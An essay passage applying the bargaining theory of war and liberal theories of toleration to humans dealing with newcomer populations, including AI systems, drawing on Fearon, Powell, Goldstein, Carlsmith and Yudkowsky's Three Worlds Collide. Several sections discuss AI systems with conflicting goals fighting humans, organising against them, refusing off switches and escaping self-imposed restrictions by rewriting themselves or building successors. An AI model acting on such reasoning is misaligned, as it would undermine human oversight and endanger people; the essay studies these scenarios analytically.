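These tests would not catch a side that understands a term and plans to break it. To detect this in AI agents, testers would need to compare an agent's promises with its choices over many trials, including some in which it would gain by breaking a promise and has no reason to think anyone is testing it. Humans should take the same tests, since the other population has as much reason to wonder what humans mean. The other population should also write half of the invented cases, because humans are unlikely to think of the ones that would surprise them.

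## Whether promises last when the balance of power changes

Two sides can agree on what a promise means and both intend to keep it, but one of them may later become strong enough to break it safely. If the other side expects this, it may prefer to attack while it can still win. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but know that at least one of them will later have reason to break it.

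The best-known account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that leaders hide their real strength and bluff. The other is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, even if each knows exactly what the other wants and neither wants a war.

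On this account, a declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much more of the world's oil, it could have demanded a great deal without going to war.

### An example with two periods

Suppose humans and a group of newcomers divide a resource worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period costs each side 10, and the winner gets the whole resource in both periods. Humans would win a first-period war with probability 0.9, but the newcomers are growing, so by the second period that probability would fall to 0.3.

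War now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to humans and 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 to the newcomers.

To keep the peace, the newcomers can let humans have all 100 in the first period. In the second, the newcomers could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so they won't accept less, which leaves at most 40 for humans. Peace therefore gives humans at most 140 over the two periods, and they do better by attacking.

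Both sides lose because the newcomers cannot bind themselves to a promise. If they could commit to giving humans 75 in the second period, humans would get 175 in total and the newcomers 25, which is more than either gets from war now. The newcomers would gladly promise this. But once they were strong, they would get 25 by keeping the promise and at least 60 by breaking it. Humans can work this out in advance, so they would doubt the promise. Victor Frankenstein had a similar fear about the creature's promise.

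Even 140 is optimistic. Fearon assumes that a side uses all its leverage once it has grown stronger. Here, that would leave humans with only the 20 they could expect from fighting in the second period.

How far can humans decline before peace becomes impossible? If *q* is their later chance of winning, the newcomers' minimum is 100 × (1 − *q*) − 10, which leaves humans 10 + 100*q*. Without a binding promise, peace is possible only if

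100 + 10 + 100*q* ≥ 170,

so *q* must be at least 0.6.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the amount the newcomers can secure by fighting rises from 10 to 60, a shift of 50, while peace saves 20. The shift would equal the saving if *q* were 0.6.

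The rule becomes stricter for patient sides that expect to share a resource indefinitely, because one good period at the start matters very little to them. If war would destroy a share *d* of everything, Powell's condition for war holds when the rising side's chance of winning is expected to grow by more than *d* / (1 − *d*). A shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of everything, but no shift is large enough if it would destroy half.

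The case for attacking early also depends on how likely humans think the newcomers are to grow stronger. Suppose humans would still win with probability 0.9 if the newcomers did not. Attacking is then worthwhile only if humans think the shift in power is more than 50% likely. After a preventive war, nobody can check whether the newcomers would have grown stronger.

### Wars without a rising power

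A similar problem arises when striking first is a big advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each side in a one-period dispute over 100 would win with 65% probability by attacking first, again at a cost of 10. Each then needs at least 55 to keep the peace, so together they need more than the 100 available. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike.

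Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, they did not reason that someone was bound to attack whatever settlement they reached. This is some evidence against Salib and Goldstein's starting point, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does.

Powell gives another reason for war, the cost of staying on guard forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In the two-period example, even if humans kept their 0.9 chance of winning, they would prefer war if guarding against the newcomers cost them more than 10 in each period. Containment could therefore end in war even if none of the newcomers had escaped.

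Historians disagree about how often fear of decline leads to war. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself is more cautious about 1914. In his view, fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders readier to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### American treaties with Native nations

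The political scientist Arthur Spirling studied what happens to the terms of agreements as one side grows stronger. For *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), he collected nearly 600 treaties that Native American nations signed with the United States between 1784 and 1911. He digitized the treaties and measured how similar they were in wording.

The treaties differed mainly in how harsh they were, meaning how much land and resources they demanded from the American Indians who signed them. Spirling's summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), explains that he used typical examples already known from historical texts to help place the treaties on a scale of harshness. He then looked at when the average treaty became more or less harsh.

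In 1871, Congress stopped the president from making treaties with the tribes and declared that the United States would no longer recognise any of them as an independent nation. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, it still agreed to honour about 368 treaties it had already ratified. Spirling found little change in the terms after that date. Treaties had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming economic and military power.

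In a treaty of February 1861, the Arapaho and Cheyenne agreed that the U.S. president, with the consent of Congress, could change any provision of their former treaties, so the older promises lasted only as long as the United States, the stronger side, wanted them to.

The study fits the second period of the example well, when the stronger side demands more. It is weaker evidence about broken promises, because Spirling measured the terms of new treaties, not how often the United States kept the old ones. Other things also changed in the 1820s, such as the demand for cotton land, and with only one rising power to study, it is hard to separate their effects from those of the shift in power.

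The analogy with another species fails in several ways. Both sides in America were human and wanted much of the same land, whereas a species that wanted something else might grow much stronger without asking for more. The shift in power also took decades, and the tribes had little chance of destroying the United States before it grew, so they lacked the choice that humans have in the example. Finally, the newcomers in America were the side that grew stronger, but humans might be in either position, depending on whom they met.

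### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Scattered systems might wage a guerrilla campaign inside human states, so they would not need a government to fight a war. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong between such systems and humans.

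Humans and AI systems could fail to agree on a peaceful division of resources because they disagree about who would win a war. The odds would be hard to estimate, since a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and weapons that work on bodies may do nothing to software. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, humans think they have a 90% chance of winning, and the AI systems think they have a 60% chance. Humans will want at least 72% of the resources and the AI systems at least 48%, so no division will satisfy both. Goldstein expects many humans to be overconfident because they will find it hard to believe that software could be an opponent.

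Power would also keep shifting. AI systems tend to improve as companies spend more on data and computing, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. Some of the most obvious bargains would also shift power. An AI system that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who allowed a system to improve itself. Fearon describes a human case from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. The war that followed harmed both countries.

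Goldstein's most original argument is about keeping a war limited once it starts. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or avoided poison gas without signing anything, because each side could see an obvious line and knew that the other could retaliate in kind. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. The same lines may not exist in a war with AI systems, which may have no civilians or cities and whose data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustrative figures, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint too, and without familiar lines, neither side may have much reason to think so.

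There are good objections to this. A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, a post on the forum LessWrong introducing the paper, remarked that negotiating with humans would be a small part of an ant's survival problem. Goldstein agrees that the theory doesn't apply when the sides are that unequal, which is why he limits it to a middle range of power. But he also argues that AI systems could improve very quickly, and the faster they improve, the less time they spend in that range.

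The theory also assumes two sides, humans and AIs, but systems that rival companies build for different customers may have no more in common with one another than with us. Goldstein expects some of them to organise anyway, perhaps through strikes or shared funds. This is possible but far from certain.

Machines might also be better than states at making promises. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, lists credible commitment among the abilities that machine intelligence may change. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that restrict their own later actions in ways another agent can verify, and that might learn of each other's commitments through a server both trust. In the two-period example, only the newcomers need to bind themselves, so it wouldn't matter that humans can't let others inspect their minds. But humans would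 have to be able to read the restriction, and they currently understand little of what happens inside these systems. A system that could rewrite itself or build a successor might also escape a restriction, even if the restriction was genuine when the system accepted it.

### A guarantor

The two gunslingers could live in peace if the town had an effective sheriff. In the two-period example, the newcomers gain at least 35 by breaking the promise of 75, and up to 55 if they leave humans only what humans could get by fighting. To deter them, a guarantor would have to threaten them with a loss of more than 55.

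A guarantor would have to remain stronger than the newcomers after they had grown, notice if they broke the promise, and be willing to punish them even at a loss to itself. It would also need to have no stake in the outcome. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the 1960 settlement in Cyprus, and Turkey cited that guarantee when it invaded in 1974. The newcomers could also offer the guarantor a share of the 55 they stand to gain from a breach.

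Powell compares binding arbitration with a lawsuit. Both parties prefer arbitration because it is cheaper, but only if the loser can't ignore the result. It is hard to think of anyone who could enforce a promise between humans and a non-human intelligence. A third civilisation is unlikely to be nearby when humans meet a second, and Salib and Goldstein accept that human courts could not enforce a promise to refrain from war.

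### Limiting or slowing the rise

A rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its future strength. In the example, if the newcomers could keep humans' later chance of winning at 0.6, they would be sure of 30 in the second period, instead of the 10 they get from a war now, so limiting themselves benefits them. Fearon thinks this explains an old custom of European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

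Giving up strength works only if a side can hand it over or destroy it, and can't easily get it back. Newcomers could scuttle ships or leave a fortress, but an AI system whose power came from its intelligence could hardly give half of it away. Goldstein suggests that humans should instead limit how fast AI systems improve and stop them from improving one another. That could work while humans are still stronger, but rival companies and governments would each have to trust the others to obey the limit, which is another commitment problem.

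If one side grows stronger from what the other concedes, such as land, the other can make the concessions small. Powell describes another model by Fearon in which no war happens as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Each time, the rising side demands the most that the other would give up rather than fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes the odds of winning. In Powell's revised version, which assumes that war destroys a fixed share of everything, only a large jump in those odds is sure to cause war.

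This might not comfort humans much, because they would avoid war but could still give up most of what they had, one acceptable step at a time. Delay doesn't help much either if it ends in a sudden shift in power, since humans could keep the peace for nine years and attack in the tenth.

### Dependence on each other

Repeated trade, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, can keep the peace only if each side is worth more to the other alive than dead. Fearon points out that repeated meetings don't keep the peace between the gunslingers in his example, however long they expect to live, because a man who is shot in the back can't retaliate.

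Suppose peace in the second period brought gains from trade worth 15 to each side, on top of the resource. Humans could then get at most 70 in that period, and only if the newcomers let them keep all 30 of the gains. Added to the 100 from the first period, that would just match the 170 they expect from war now. If the newcomers used their strength to keep the gains for themselves, humans would still attack.

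Mutual dependence stops helping to keep promises if it becomes one-sided. If a non-human population that relied on human power stations began learning to build its own, humans might think it was preparing to break the agreement, though it might only want to protect itself from blackouts.

### Assets at risk

Medieval rulers often handed over relatives as hostages to guarantee their promises. After the English captured King John II of France, they released him in 1360 to raise his ransom, and his son Louis was among the hostages. Louis escaped in 1363. John then voluntarily returned to England, which neither Fearon's nor Powell's model would lead us to expect, and died there as a prisoner.

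In the two-period example, the newcomers would have to hand over something worth more than 55 to them that humans could still destroy in the second period. Ideally it would be worth little to humans, who might otherwise keep it even if the newcomers behaved well. Goldstein doubts that AI systems have anything like this. A copy of a system makes a poor hostage when other copies are running elsewhere. He does mention the published "price list" that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear war. A version for AI might name, for each human city, the cluster of computers that humans would destroy if the city were attacked. The threat would work only if the systems needed those computers and couldn't move to others first.

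Taking members of another species hostage to secure a promise would be wrong if they were innocent and could suffer. A deposit of money or fuel is better, but the same deposit matters less to the newcomers as they grow richer.

### Divided power within each side

A promise is harder to break if several people have to agree to break it and some of them would be worse off if they did. This requires courts, assemblies or regions that have real power of their own and interests that differ from the leader's.

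The same division can make a promise harder to keep. In the 1780s, the United States guaranteed land to Native nations but could not keep its own citizens off it. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from that land, but more kept coming.

Leaders may also gain from a war that their side as a whole would do better to avoid. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose the ruling faction gets 80% of whatever its side has and the opposition gets the rest. The rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90% chance if they win a war. The two sides are dividing a resource worth 100, and a war would destroy a tenth of it and give the winner what is left. If the rulers' side has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 54 to that side on average. But the rulers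 would refuse any peaceful offer below about 80, and the other side would do better to fight than to offer more than 64. Dividing power helps in this case only if it reduces what rulers gain by staying in power.

Newcomers might be much less divided. A hive with one mind would have no internal dissent, and neither would thousands of AI copies with identical goals. Goldstein would like AI systems to have varied designs and loyalties to different human states, so that they would struggle to act together against humans. But these divisions would also make it hard for them to make a promise that bound them all.

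### A reputation with later newcomers

Humans who expect to meet other populations later have a reason to keep their promises to the first population. That reason is strong only if the later populations will learn whether humans kept those promises, think their own position is similar, and could withhold something humans want.

Failing to honour its treaties did the early United States some harm. By 1786, ten Native nations and confederacies had formed an alliance in response. As the country grew, its bad reputation mattered less, because it had less need of the remaining nations' goodwill and they had fewer other powers to turn to.

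Reputation works better with AI in one respect, because companies release new systems every few months and those systems learn from text that describes how humans treated earlier ones. Humans could start building a record now by making modest promises to AI systems and keeping them even when nobody could force them to. But they could not assume that a later system would care what had happened to an earlier one.

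Concern for reputation can also cause wars. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a hopeless war to show that it is hard to subdue. Humans who expected many visitors might refuse a reasonable request from the first because they worried about what later ones would ask for.

### When one side needs nothing

Suppose the newcomers are certain to win a war in the second period and would lose nothing by fighting it. No guarantor could deter them, and they could rescue or replace any hostage. They would have no use for trade and no reason to care what weaker populations thought. They could take all 100 in that period, so peace would be worth only 100 to humans, compared with 170 from going to war now.

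Compensating humans in advance could still prevent a war. If the newcomers could give humans an extra 70 in the first period, beyond the shared resource, humans would do as well as they would by fighting. The newcomers would end up with 30, more than the 10 they expect from war. The compensation would have to be something humans could use before the balance changed, or something hard to take back, such as knowledge of how to cure a disease. But if losing the second period meant humans would die, it is hard to imagine what could make up for it.

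The only other protection would be a norm of keeping promises that the stronger side followed even when it gained nothing by doing so. People sometimes keep promises to the dying, who can't reward or punish them, and John II went back to his captors. Fearon's account allows for this, because the temptation to break a promise depends on what a side wants, and a side might want to be honest. While the newcomers still had other reasons to behave well, humans would have to find out whether they had such a norm and whether it covered promises to outsiders.

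## Which of its norms humans could tolerate

A population could keep every promise it made to humans and still have customs that humans found horrifying. Treaties about land and trade don't settle how much of this humans should put up with. Much depends on who bears the harm:

- Nobody outside the practice, as when adults fast for a month or fill their houses with paperclips.
- The population's own members, as when parents kill most of their young.
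- Humans, as when newcomers release poison gas at their festivals.
- Third parties, as when newcomers hunt dolphins for sport.

Customs that harm humans are the simplest to judge, though not necessarily to stop, because nearly every legal and moral system allows self-defence, as do Fasan's rules for dealings between species. Tolerating customs that harm nobody else could still be difficult, because the two sides may disagree about what harm is. Bohlander, in *Joining the “Galactic Club”*, points out that a practice humans consider harmless could seriously distress another species in ways humans can't anticipate. If the newcomers hunted dolphins, humans would find it awkward to object, because the newcomers could ask about human slaughterhouses.

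Customs that harm the population's own members are the hardest for any theory of toleration to handle. The adults will say that humans have no right to interfere in their family life, but the members they harm may disagree.

### A species that eats its young

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) develops the problem that Darwin raised with his hive bees. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human starship meets a species whose parents each have about a hundred young and eat nearly all of them. The custom began when food was scarce. Adults punished any parent who hid a child, and the rest of their morality developed around this rule, so their word for "good" means eating children.

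They have long since stopped fighting wars among themselves, but the adults still eat their young, who have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest as they are eaten. They now have the technology to limit births but choose not to use it. The adults love their young and regard overcoming that love as the noblest sacrifice.

Yudkowsky evidently designed the species to be as difficult as possible for a tolerant reader. The adults are sincere and peaceful, and their custom does humans no harm, so the only reason to interfere is for the sake of the young.

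### The freedom to leave

The political theorist Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago*, pictures a free society as a group of islands with overlapping and competing authorities, none of which rules the rest. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the members of each association set its rules and can enforce them, and anyone who won't comply leaves or is excluded. This protects even people who don't care about freedom, because they can live by beliefs they never chose. The society as a whole is liberal because people can move between the islands.

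Kukathas wrote about human groups. If humans extended his approach to the child-eaters, they would not interfere with the custom, but they would insist that any member be free to leave.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and grow up expecting to obey. By the time the law lets them leave, they may have no money, no trade and several children. Okin also asked why a woman should have to give up her family and religion to be treated fairly.

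Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, recognises that what a right of exit amounts to depends on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person who wants to leave. Kukathas still disagrees with Okin because they start from different ideas of what liberalism is for. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* describes one kind of liberal who thinks that a way of life that restricts women's education and work is wrong, and that the state should normally intervene. Another kind thinks that the state has no wrong to correct as long as people can leave.

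The child-eaters' young are an extreme case of Okin's objection. They die at about the age of a human ten-year-old, so a right to leave on reaching adulthood would be worthless to them. To leave earlier, they would have to know they were going to be eaten, get out of the pen and find someone able to feed them.

Some adults could not leave either. A worker from a hive might die within days on its own, and an AI agent might run only on its group's computers. Their exit right has to include a place that can keep them alive, which someone else must provide. If only the group knows how to make the food they need, it could force them back by withholding it. A treaty could require the group to supply anyone who leaves, or to teach humans how to make the food. An exit right would protect nobody in a hive with a single mind, because no member could want to leave.

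Leaving also does little for a parent who thinks the custom is wrong. She might save her own young, but she would lose everyone else she knew and the killing would go on. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience but argue that his theory does not adequately protect it.

### Rawls's minimum

John Rawls took a less permissive view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought liberal societies should treat "decent" non-liberal societies as equals and not press them to become liberal. A decent society must have no aggressive aims, respect basic human rights and consult its members, and its officials must sincerely believe that its laws serve the common good. His invented example, Kazanistan, reserves high office for Muslims but does not persecute other religions.

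Rawls's short list of human rights includes the right to life, with the means to live and some security, and freedom from slavery. It also includes some freedom of conscience and the rights to own personal property and to have similar cases treated alike. He would require decent societies to let dissenters emigrate and to help them do so.

The child-eaters meet part of this standard, since they are peaceful, sincere and perhaps careful to consult one another, but they fail it because they kill their young. In a note, Rawls considers a similar case, a society resembling the Aztecs that threatens nobody else but enslaves its lower class and keeps young people for human sacrifice. He would first try to make its rulers see that they can't take part in wider cooperation without respecting human rights. If the abuses were very serious and sanctions did not work, he would accept force.

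It is less clear that a list of human rights can serve as the minimum standard for beings with different needs. Rawls's list includes a right to the means to live, which would give software a claim to electricity, but it would not protect software from unauthorised copying, which no human has had to fear. A species that laid a million eggs, as some fish do, could not respect a right to life for each of them.

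The list needs to be translated for another species. For each right, humans could ask what it protects for them and then what would protect the same thing in the other species. If the right to life exists because people are aware of their lives and want to go on living, it covers the child-eaters' talking young but not a fish's eggs. Humans would still be choosing the reasons behind each right, so they should also ask the supposed victims. The young in the story say clearly that they don't want to die, which is better evidence than either the adults' account of the custom or a human's disgust at it.

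### Objecting, refusing trade, offering refuge and intervening

Humans could object to the custom under any of these theories, because even Kukathas's approach lets people criticise their neighbours. But in the story, the ship's expert on aliens warns against persuading the child-eaters. They have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to see the custom as a terrible crime, they might hunt one another to extinction. Objecting could also be dangerous for humans, because in some of the child-eaters' own fiction, aliens who spare their children are monsters whom the heroes must wipe out.

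Humans might refuse to trade either to avoid helping with the killing or to end the custom. To avoid helping, they can refuse to sell fences for the pens and go on selling unrelated goods, such as telescopes. To end the custom, they would have to withhold something the adults value more than doing what they believe is right, and there may be no such thing. A general boycott would also remove one of the main reasons for the two sides to keep the peace.

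Humans could instead make trade conditional on a promise to stop. In 1808 Alexander Walker, a British officer, persuaded Jadeja chiefs in western India to agree in writing to stop the killing of newborn daughters. Decades later, British officials still found very few girls in many Jadeja families, and in 1870 the colonial government passed a law that let it register births and police the communities it suspected. The case suggests that such a promise is of little use unless someone can count the children. It is an imperfect guide to another species. Jadeja families killed daughters largely because of the rules and costs of marriage, which reformers could try to change, whereas the child-eaters think the killing is good in itself. The British were also extending their power over India, so Indians had reason to doubt their motives.

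Offering refuge fits all three theories best. It would make Kukathas's right to leave usable in practice, partly answer Okin's objection, and provide the help with emigration that Rawls wanted. The difficulty is the number of young who might need it. A million parents would have 100 million young, of whom about a million would survive at home. A refuge that took in only 1% of the rest would receive 990,000, almost as many as survived at home.

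Those young would grow up, and the humans in the story don't know what to do with them once they want to eat their own babies. If they gave up the custom but still had a hundred young each, their numbers would grow a hundredfold every generation, so the refuge would have to require residents to limit births. This is a serious demand, but residents could accept it as adults, and it is much easier to defend than imposing the same limit on the whole species. The parents at home would probably regard any human who took their young without permission as a kidnapper.

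The remaining option is force, but comparing death tolls is a suspect way to justify it. A war that killed all million adults would cause about a hundredth as many deaths as the custom does in a single generation, so the comparison would justify almost any war, even one that exterminated the species. It also leaves out whether the war would succeed, who would raise the orphans, and whether humans had understood the custom. The humans in *The Super Happy People*, a later part of the story, consider wiping out the child-eaters, imprisoning them for ever on suicide watch, or leaving them alone, and find all three unacceptable.

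Force could be justified in principle here, because the victims are unwilling and can say so. But humans would need good evidence that they could end the killing without destroying the species, and they should first propose having fewer births, which would prevent starvation just as well. Sidgwick expected a superior bee to find this kind of milder solution. The adults might still refuse, because they have come to value the sacrifice for its own sake.

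### Carlsmith's case for restraint

"Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith argues that humans should not only want different things from Clippy but also give some weight to what other agents want, simply because those agents want it. He would not give every wish the same weight, since some agents are sadists.

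Much of his case rests on boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and property. He calls a wish about what others do inside their own boundaries a "meddling preference". To test the idea, he imagines a human sect that is kind, honest and law-abiding but spends all its spare money on paperclips. Most liberals would leave the sect alone, as they do stamp collectors.

Carlsmith then supposes that the sect lawfully becomes the most powerful group on Earth and will use most of the future's resources for paperclips, while everyone else keeps their rights and a generous amount of space. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of problem from an invasion. Other people could compete with the sect for unclaimed resources, but its taste for paperclips would not justify attacking it. His reason is partly practical. The more differences in values people accept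 as grounds for force, the more they will have to choose between constant violence and making everyone the same.

He does not extend this restraint to the child-eaters. He accepts that outsiders may cross a boundary to stop torture, genocide or the abuse of children. The justification is often that someone inside is violating another person's boundary, and a child has its own boundary even inside its parents' territory. He would mostly leave a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers alone, even if it contained very little happiness.

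Carlsmith is also unusually open to tolerating agents without feelings. He imagines aliens who judge minds by some feature of their own and conclude that humans lack it. Humans would not want those aliens to treat them as mere objects, which gives humans some reason not to apply the same kind of test to others.

He admits that this approach leaves a lot unsettled, including when something becomes property and how far a society may tax its rich paperclip makers to help its poor. It also isn't neutral, because deciding which boundaries matter requires specific human values. And a world could respect every boundary and still lose love, beauty and even consciousness, if the agents who cared about them had too little power to preserve them.

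One objection is that restraint benefits only agents who return it. Carlsmith raises this himself when he asks whether the aliens or AI systems he bows to will "bow back". He discusses Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to put electric fences around his camp. A bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, although they did not return his regard.

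Treadwell could have respected the bears just as much from behind a fence. Carlsmith likewise says that liberal societies need force to defend themselves, so his kind of restraint doesn't require humans to be defenceless. But if humans never interfere with the newcomers' way of life while the newcomers keep trying to change the human one, the newcomers' norms will probably spread. Unlike bears, the newcomers can talk, so humans can offer them tolerance on the condition that it is mutual.

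The objection is harder to answer when one side is far stronger. Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance usually depend on the two sides having roughly comparable power. He thinks humans and AI systems may pass through a period when this is true, and that tolerance could help then. Afterwards, only the stronger side's ethics would protect the weaker one.

Some persons might not have those ethics either. Humans tolerate one another partly because they can hurt and help one another, and partly because they recognise their own fears in other people. An artificial person with a radically different nature might have none of these reasons, and the two kinds might then be unable to live together peacefully. This may be too pessimistic about beings that can reason and bargain, and nobody has yet met one with such a nature. Even if it is right, it supports living apart more than attacking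 first.

### When humans are the ones with the intolerable custom

Yudkowsky's story then puts humans in the child-eaters' position. A third species, the self-named Super Happy People, arrives and is far more advanced than the other two. They abolished their own suffering once they had the technology, and they feel the pain of others as their own. They are appalled that humans still allow bodily pain, embarrassment and unhappy love affairs, and ask them to end these. The human captain replies that humans have chosen to live this way. The aliens' envoy answers that choice matters less to her species than to his.

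In *Three Worlds Decide*, the Super Happy People propose that all three species change. They would alter the child-eaters' young so that the adults ate them before they became self-aware. These young would still run, scream and make simple objections, so even a spoken protest would no longer be evidence of a victim. In return, humans and the Super Happy People would have extra young and eat most of them just before they became self-aware. Humans would also give up pain, and the Super Happy People would learn to make art that humans liked and develop a sense of humour. The Super Happy People expect the child-eaters to refuse, and they plan to use force.

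The captain observes that this is more than humans had thought to offer the child-eaters. That is a fair criticism of the humans, but a party can be compensated without having consented. The deal also treats a wish to eat children as something to trade on equal terms with a wish to stop it.

If humans use a rule to justify interfering with the child-eaters, a stronger species could use the same rule against humans. A rule that allows force to prevent serious suffering among those who have not agreed to suffer would save the child-eaters' young, but it would also let the Super Happy People alter human children, who never agreed to a life that includes pain. A narrower rule that allows force only to stop the killing of beings who can say that they want to live would still protect the young and keep the Super Happy People from interfering with human families.

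The narrower rule would also leave farm animals unprotected, and humans might distrust it because it suits them. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. A species that counted an animal's struggle as an objection could see this killing much as humans see the child-eaters, and it might not accept speech as the test for protection. Newcomers that were software might see the deletion of AI systems the same way.

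### What joining an interstellar order could cost

Bohlander asks what would happen if extraterrestrials already had a network with its own laws and invited humans to join. He goes through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with 173 parties by 2019, and considers which rights humans could give up in exchange for membership.

He thinks humans could not give up equal dignity, recognition as persons before the law, the bans on torture and slavery, or the core of self-determination. He also thinks the network should let them leave. He finds more room to bargain over trial procedures, movement, speech and forms of government, because human countries already handle these in many ways. The treaty does not abolish the death penalty, so joining a network that used it might be acceptable.

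Bohlander's division doesn't follow the treaty's ranking. The treaty forbids governments to suspend certain rights even in an emergency, including the right not to be punished for an act that was legal at the time. Bohlander thinks humans might bargain over that right. He would not bargain over equality between men and women, which isn't among the rights the treaty protects from suspension.

He expects the hardest negotiations to be about religion. Member species that had come to see religion as a cause of war might require newcomers to give up public worship. Privacy could also be difficult, since a species with a collective mind might see no use for it. Such a species might not understand individual rights but still claim rights for one hive against another.

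Other demands could go beyond the treaty. A reviewer of Bohlander's article suggested that the network might forbid humans to slaughter animals for food, or even to harm a butterfly by accident. It might also treat intelligent machines as citizens but limit their reproduction. Bohlander thinks a voluntary network would probably interfere as little as possible with its members. He also considers a network that makes its common rules optional but gives full benefits only to members that adopt all of them. Poorer or weaker species might then find it hard to refuse the rules.

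Bohlander is least convincing about families. He notes that a species that spawns many offspring at once may have no use for the human idea of a family, and concludes that each species could easily keep control of family life and children's rights. That would protect human parents from the Super Happy People, but it would also let the child-eaters keep eating children. A narrower clause could let the network protect any child who could ask for its help, but humans would have to accept that human children might ask for it too.
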